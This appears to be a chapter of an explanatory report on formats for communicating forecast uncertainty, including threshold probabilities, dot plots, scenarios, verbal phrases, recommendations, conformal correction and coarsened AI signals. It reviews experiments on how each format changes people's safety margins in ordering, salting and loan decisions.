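The storeroom example suggests why an interval is hard to use. Suppose the forecast is 1,000 bags, σ is 100 and a shortage costs twice as much as a surplus. The newsvendor rule then gives a protection level of 2/3, or an order of 1,043 bags. A 50% interval runs from 933 to 1,067 and a 95% interval from 804 to 1,196, so the right order isn't at either end of either interval. The manager still has to work out how far above the middle to order. Goodwin, Önkal and Thomson calculated that a simple rule of thumb, applied to 85% intervals, would have led to nearly optimal decisions, so the intervals were useful but people needed a rule for turning them into orders.

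The result may partly reflect the mild costs. At two to one, the best margin is less than half a standard deviation, and people gain little by getting it right. But interval plots also did poorly in the bus game, where the costs were different. Even after 40 rounds, some people who saw an interval could be expected to make decisions worth less than 70% of the best possible, as could some who saw a single number.

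### The chance of crossing a threshold

A forecaster can also give the probability of the event that matters. Some players in the road-salting game saw messages such as "there is a 20% chance the temperature will be 32°F or less". In the game, salt costs $1,000 and a freeze on an untreated road costs $6,000, so salting costs less on average when the chance of a freeze is above 1,000/6,000, or about 17%. This is the newsvendor rule for a yes-or-no decision.

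Joslyn and LeClerc compared four formats. The table gives the results for the 150 players who started with the more accurate forecasts. The loss is the average amount per night by which a player's choices fell short of the best ones, after removing the effect of luck.

| What players saw | Loss per night | Trust in the forecast (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature only | $330 | 2.1 |
| Temperature and advice on whether to salt | $293 | 2.2 |
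| Temperature and a percentage chance of freezing | $223 | 2.6 |
| Temperature and "20 out of 100 days like this" | $205 | 2.8 |

Players given either kind of probability did clearly better than those given only the temperature, and they trusted the forecasts more. When the forecast error doubled, they also adjusted their safety margin in the right direction, raising their salting from 64% to 72% on the same nights when the others cut theirs.

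The benefit has two limits. Players who started with the less accurate forecasts did about equally well with all four formats, so a bad first experience may cancel the advantage. Probabilities also made some players less careful when the risk was low but still high enough to justify salting the road. On nights with a 17% to 23% chance of freezing, players who saw a percentage left the road unsalted 65% of the time, compared with 51% for those who saw only the temperature. The few players who reported a percentage cutoff for salting gave an average of about 31%, nearly twice the best cutoff.

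For the storeroom, the same format would list order sizes with the chance of running short at each: 10% at 1,128 bags, 5% at 1,164 and 1% at 1,233. Because a missing bag costs so much more than a surplus one, the manager should order 1,233. If people already neglect a 20% risk, many managers would probably order too few, though nobody tested costs that uneven.

### Quantile dot plots

A quantile dot plot shows the range of possible outcomes as dots stacked along a timeline. In a plot with 20 dots, each dot stands for a 5% chance. *Quantile Dot Plot Example*, an interactive demonstration, explains how to use one. A rider willing to miss two buses in 20 counts two dots from the left and arrives at that time. The rider sets the protection level by choosing how many dots to count, and can read the resulting margin from the plot without a formula.

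In *When(ish) is My Bus?* (2016), Kay, Kola and colleagues developed the dot plot format for phone screens. People's estimates of probabilities varied about 1.15 times less with dot plots than with density plots, which show the same information as a smooth hill. That is a modest improvement in chart reading, and it does not show whether people would make better decisions.

In the bus game, people who saw 50-dot plots ended up earning about 97% of the best possible average, five percentage points more than people who saw a single arrival time. The dot-plot group also made more consistent choices. Plots of the chance that the bus had not yet arrived by each minute did nearly as well, although earlier work had suggested that the public finds such curves confusing.

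Players with the best displays improved with practice, by about five points over the 40 rounds, and they saw after every round whether they had caught the bus. A manager who orders once a week would need about nine months to place 40 orders.

Dot plots are also poorly suited to high protection levels. Each dot in a 50-dot plot stands for 2%, so the plot cannot show the 1% level that the storeroom needs. Adding dots does not easily solve this, because in the earlier study people read crowded plots on small screens no better than they read density plots.

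### Scenarios

Scenarios describe in words how the future might turn out. Planners use them to stop people fixing on a single outcome. The Grand Forks outlook was similar in that it gave one flood crest for a dry spring and another for a normal one. The 2019 experiment by Goodwin and colleagues mainly tested whether scenarios have this effect, though it also measured how narrowly students judged the spread of sales.

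All 68 students saw 20 weeks of past sales for six products. One group saw nothing else. The other two groups also read an optimistic and a pessimistic story about each product, such as good reviews that might raise demand and a supplier dispute that might cut it. The stories were mild for one of these two groups and dramatic for the other. Students then forecast the next week's sales and divided a factory's capacity of 750 units among the products.

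The scenarios made the forecasts worse. The average error was 16.9 units without scenarios, 24.3 with mild ones and 23.4 with dramatic ones, while ordinary forecasting software had an average error of 10.7. Production plans were also worse, with expected sales of 665 units without scenarios and 628 and 643 with them. The main purpose of the scenarios was to get students to allow for a wider spread of sales, but students who read them did not.

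People already give too much weight to the latest figure, and the scenarios strengthened that habit. When last week's sales of a product were 10 units above average, students without scenarios forecast about 11 units too high, and students with scenarios about 15. Goodwin and colleagues conclude that students paid attention to the scenario that matched the latest movement and discounted the other. The students still rated the scenarios' usefulness for forecasting at more than 4 out of 5.

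The experiment put scenarios at a disadvantage because the researchers generated the sales figures at random around a fixed average of 125. Neither story contained real information, so paying attention to it could only do harm. A story about a real supplier dispute might improve a forecast. But the unchanged spread is evidence against using scenarios to widen a margin, whatever they contain.

### Words instead of numbers

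Many forecasters, and most chatbots, describe uncertainty with phrases such as "likely" or "little chance", which different readers take to mean different probabilities. USC Information Sciences Institute's *When Probably Isn't Enough* describes a comparison of 17 such phrases, in which several language models, including GPT-4, assigned some of them different probabilities than people did. Those models are now old, but the comparison shows that a phrase from an AI system may not mean what the reader assumes.

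Bodenberger and Thommes (2026), in *Words or numbers?*, found in a laboratory experiment that the vagueness of phrases used to express probability interferes with decisions, in addition to the mistakes people make when converting those phrases to numbers. They advise managers to use numerical probabilities when possible.

Numbers can also make people rely too little on an AI system's advice. In *Are numerical or verbal explanations of AI the key*, Papenkordt, Ngonga Ngomo and Thommes (2025) gave 441 people advice from a classification algorithm. Numerical explanations helped them spot errors, but they relied on the advice much less than its stated certainty justified. Verbal explanations made them rely on it more, including when it was wrong, and combining the two increased blind trust further. For a safety margin, too little reliance is usually the less harmful mistake, because a manager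 who only partly trusts a good forecast keeps some extra stock, whereas fully trusting a bad one leads to a shortage.

### A ready-made quantile or recommended action

The forecaster can also do the calculation and give people one figure to act on, such as an order of 1,233 bags. In the bus game, some people read a sentence stating a time and the probability that the bus would come then or later, which is a quantile forecast in words. People who read the 60% or 99% version did nearly as well as those shown dot plots, while people who read the 85% version did about as badly as those shown a single time. There is no obvious reason why the middle level should be worst. The 408 players were split among ten displays, with only about 40 people for each, so chance may explain part of the result. Still, one stated level suits only some users, whereas a dot plot lets each user pick a level.

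Advice on what to do is simpler still. In the salting game, a computer aid recommended salt whenever the chance of a freeze reached 17%. Always following it would have produced the best choice every night, but players often overrode it, so their results were not statistically better than those of players who saw only the temperature.

False alarms are one reason people stop following advice. LeClerc and Joslyn (2015), in *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making*, varied how often a decision aid recommended salting roads on nights that turned out not to freeze. According to Insurance Journal's *How ‘Crying Wolf’ in Bad Weather Warnings Erodes Public Compliance* (2015), even the best possible advice gave 29 false alarms in 45 recommendations, or 64%. When a more cautious aid gave 38 in 56, or 68%, people followed the advice less often, trusted it less and made worse decisions.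 The effect was moderate, but it came from a small increase in caution. Designers who secretly make recommendations more cautious to protect users may therefore lose some of that protection when users start to ignore them.

People may use a recommendation better if they can see what it is based on. The most successful players in Baek and colleagues' inventory game saw the AI system's reasons as well as its advice. Their screen also showed past demand, incoming stock and costs, which gave them grounds for accepting or changing a recommendation. The aid in the salting game gave no reasons for its advice.

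### Does admitting uncertainty cost trust?

Forecasters often leave out the margin of error because they fear that people will stop listening. Some evidence supports this fear. People tend to trust exact numbers more, and experiments have found that they prefer overconfident advisers to well-calibrated ones when they can't easily check who was right.

In *Are People More or Less Likely to Follow Advice*, Gaertig and Simmons (2023) tested whether showing uncertainty changes how likely people are to follow advice. Their 12 studies had 17,615 participants. In most of the studies, people predicted the results of upcoming sports matches for money, then saw a statistical model's best guess, such as a combined score of 45 points in a football game. Half also read that there was a 75% chance of a total between 30 and 60. People could then keep their own prediction or switch to the model's.

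In all but one of the studies, people were more inclined to follow advice that came with an interval, though the difference was often not statistically significant in a single study. Overall, they chose advice with an interval about three percentage points more often. The result held for models and human advisers, for narrower and wider intervals, and whether or not people had seen the adviser's record. Together with the higher trust ratings in the salting game, this is strong evidence that giving an honest range does not make people less willing to use advice.

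The same result is a problem for anyone who uses trust to measure success, because the interval made people more willing to follow the advice whether it was good or random. Participants could also only accept or adjust a best guess, and did not have to decide how much margin to keep in case the guess was wrong.

### Correcting an interval with conformal prediction

Every format that shows a range or a probability depends on the numbers being right. When an AI system's intervals are too narrow, conformal prediction can correct them. Suppose an AI system gives the storeroom a "90%" interval each week, and the manager has nine weeks of records:

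| Week | AI interval | Bags used | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 920 to 1,080 | 1,010 | −70 |
| 2 | 900 to 1,060 | 1,095 | 35 |
| 3 | 950 to 1,110 | 1,000 | −50 |
| 4 | 930 to 1,090 | 1,060 | −30 |
| 5 | 960 to 1,120 | 905 | 55 |
| 6 | 910 to 1,070 | 975 | −65 |
| 7 | 940 to 1,100 | 1,085 | −15 |
| 8 | 920 to 1,080 | 1,100 | 20 |
| 9 | 950 to 1,110 | 1,030 | −80 |

1. The manager scores each week by how far actual use fell outside the interval. A negative score means it fell inside, and its size is the distance to the nearer end.
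2. The manager sorts the scores from lowest to highest.
3. For 90% coverage with n past weeks, the manager takes the score in position 0.9 × (n + 1), rounded up. With nine weeks this is the ninth score, 55.
4. The manager adds that score to both ends of the next interval. If the AI gives 930 to 1,090 for week 10, the corrected interval is 875 to 1,145.

The method works because, if week 10 is no different in kind from the other nine weeks, its score is equally likely to take any of the ten ranks. It therefore has a one in ten chance of being the highest, and use can fall outside the corrected interval only when that happens. This reasoning doesn't assume a bell curve or require knowing how the AI system works.

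High protection levels need long records, however. A 99% interval requires at least 99 past weeks, nearly two years, because with fewer the formula selects a score beyond the end of the list. A 99.9% interval requires 999 weeks, or about 19 years. A manager who cares only about shortages should apply the method only to the top of the range, since a 90% interval can have all its misses on the high side.

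Epstein and colleagues used 500 of their estimation questions to measure the misses of three language models and another 500 to test the correction. The correction raised the coverage of the models' 99% intervals from about 65% to about 99%. The corrected intervals were much wider, but a score that penalises both width and misses still improved by about 59% at the 99% level and 25% at the 90% level.

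Asch and colleagues used a version for weather that updates after every forecast. It pads both ends of the interval, adding padding after a miss and removing a little after a success. For 90% coverage, a miss adds nine times as much as a success removes, so the padding settles where one forecast in ten misses. With a step of 20 bags, the storeroom would add 18 bags to each end after a miss and remove 2 after a success. Average coverage for the three AI weather systems came within one percentage point of the target within days. A standard measure of overall forecast quality barely changed, so the method did not reach its target by making every interval needlessly wide.

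### Where the correction fails

The ranking argument fails when the new case differs from the old ones, as happened in the engineering tests of the method. The language-model result has the same limit. Both sets of 500 questions came from the same school competition, so a correction learned from them may not work for forecasts of hospital supplies.

The updating version can adjust to a change, but only after its intervals have missed. Suppose the storeroom's true σ doubles from 75 to 150 because a new ward opens. The intervals would miss about 41% of the time, and with a step of 20 bags, the padding at each end would grow by about six bags a week at first. It needs to grow by 123 bags, so the correction would take more than 20 weeks. A larger step reacts faster but makes the interval's width vary more in ordinary weeks.

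The guarantee also covers only the average over time. A storeroom's intervals could be accurate for most of the year, miss repeatedly during the flu season, and still average 90% coverage. Asch and colleagues state that their guarantee does not hold for extreme weather, which fits the small gain for extreme rain and snow. The correction improved coverage on extremely hot days but did not perfect it. They also fitted a separate correction for every place, so the method loses the information that forecasts for neighbouring places tend to miss together, which is needed to plan stock for a shared depot.

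A conformal interval changes a margin automatically if software uses the interval's upper end as the order quantity. If a person sets the margin, the result still depends on the same judgement that failed in the 2010 production experiment.

### Signals made coarser on purpose

Some researchers have tried giving people less information. Dreyfuss and Hoong (2025), in *Calibrated Coarsening*, asked 150 loan specialists to approve loan applications if they thought the borrower would repay on time and reject the rest, with a bonus of 10 cents for each correct decision. Some saw an AI system's exact score, some saw only whether it was above or below a threshold of 30%, 50% or 70%, and some saw no score.

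Specialists who saw only whether the score was above 50% did best. They were four percentage points more accurate and about 7% faster than those who saw the exact score, and six points more accurate than those with no AI. When offered the full score, over half chose a yes-or-no signal or no AI at all instead.

A less detailed forecast can improve decisions because people misuse the detailed one. Suppose the right decision is to approve any loan applicant with more than a 50% chance of repaying, but a specialist who distrusts the AI rejects an applicant at 58% and approves one at 80%. If the AI shows both only as "above 50%", the specialist judges them as a group whose average chance is well above 50%, and is more likely to approve both.

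The right threshold depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. The 50% threshold was right because all mistakes were equally bad, and the thresholds of 30% and 70% gave worse results. For the storeroom, the useful signal would be whether the chance of a shortage exceeds 1%. Utrecht's traffic light for prostate movement is a coarse signal of this kind.

The AI's score in the experiment also included everything the specialists could learn from reading the application, so they had nothing useful to add. A manager who knows a ward is about to close has more reason to want the full forecast than those specialists did.

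### An AI that understates its certainty

*Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration*, a preprint from November 2026, tested whether people can learn good judgement from the probabilities an AI system shows. The researchers asked 300 novices to judge the chance that a white blood cell in an image was cancerous. The novices practised with correct answers, then with the predictions of a system that was right about 94% of the time, and finally worked without help. One group saw the system's original probabilities, which were too cautious for its accuracy. A second saw corrected probabilities, which matched its accuracy and were often close to 0% or 100%. A third saw only its verdicts.

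Only the first group became better calibrated. Their calibration error, where zero is perfect, fell from 0.063 to 0.041, while the other groups stayed at about 0.065. The first group seem to have learned mainly to be less sure of themselves. They gave fewer extreme answers, but the proportion of cells they classified correctly rose by only three or four percentage points, about the same as in the other groups.

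This result does not justify showing users false error figures. Novices who saw the cautious probabilities learned better habits for working alone, but a manager who sets a margin while looking at the forecast needs accurate probabilities, because exaggerated error leads to unused stock. Still, the study suggests that a system that nearly always reports high confidence may make its users overconfident when they have to decide without it.

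### Which formats changed the margin

| Format | Effect in experiments | Did the margin change? |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of crossing a threshold | People salted more when the risk was high and less when it was low | Yes, usually for the better, but too small for modest risks |
| Dot plots | People chose better times to arrive at the stop | Yes, for the better |
| One stated quantile | Good results at two levels, none at a third | Yes, at some levels |
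| Prediction interval | People adjusted less to unequal costs | Yes, for the worse |
| Recommended action | Little effect on its own in the salting game | Hardly |
| Scenarios | Less accurate central forecasts, no wider spread | No, the forecast moved instead |
| Interval added to advice | People followed the best guess slightly more often | Not measured, only trust in the advice |
| Yes-or-no AI signal | More accurate loan approvals | Not measured, only the decision |
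| Cautious AI probabilities | Better calibration later, without the AI | Not measured, only understanding |
| Conformal correction | Intervals close to their stated coverage | Not tested with people |

The two formats that clearly improved margins let people weigh a probability against their own costs, and in both experiments people saw the result after every decision. The road-salting game had 120 rounds and the bus game had 40. The best protection level was 83% in the salting game and 67% in the production experiment. It is still unknown whether the same displays would help a manager who needs 99% protection and rarely sees a shortage.
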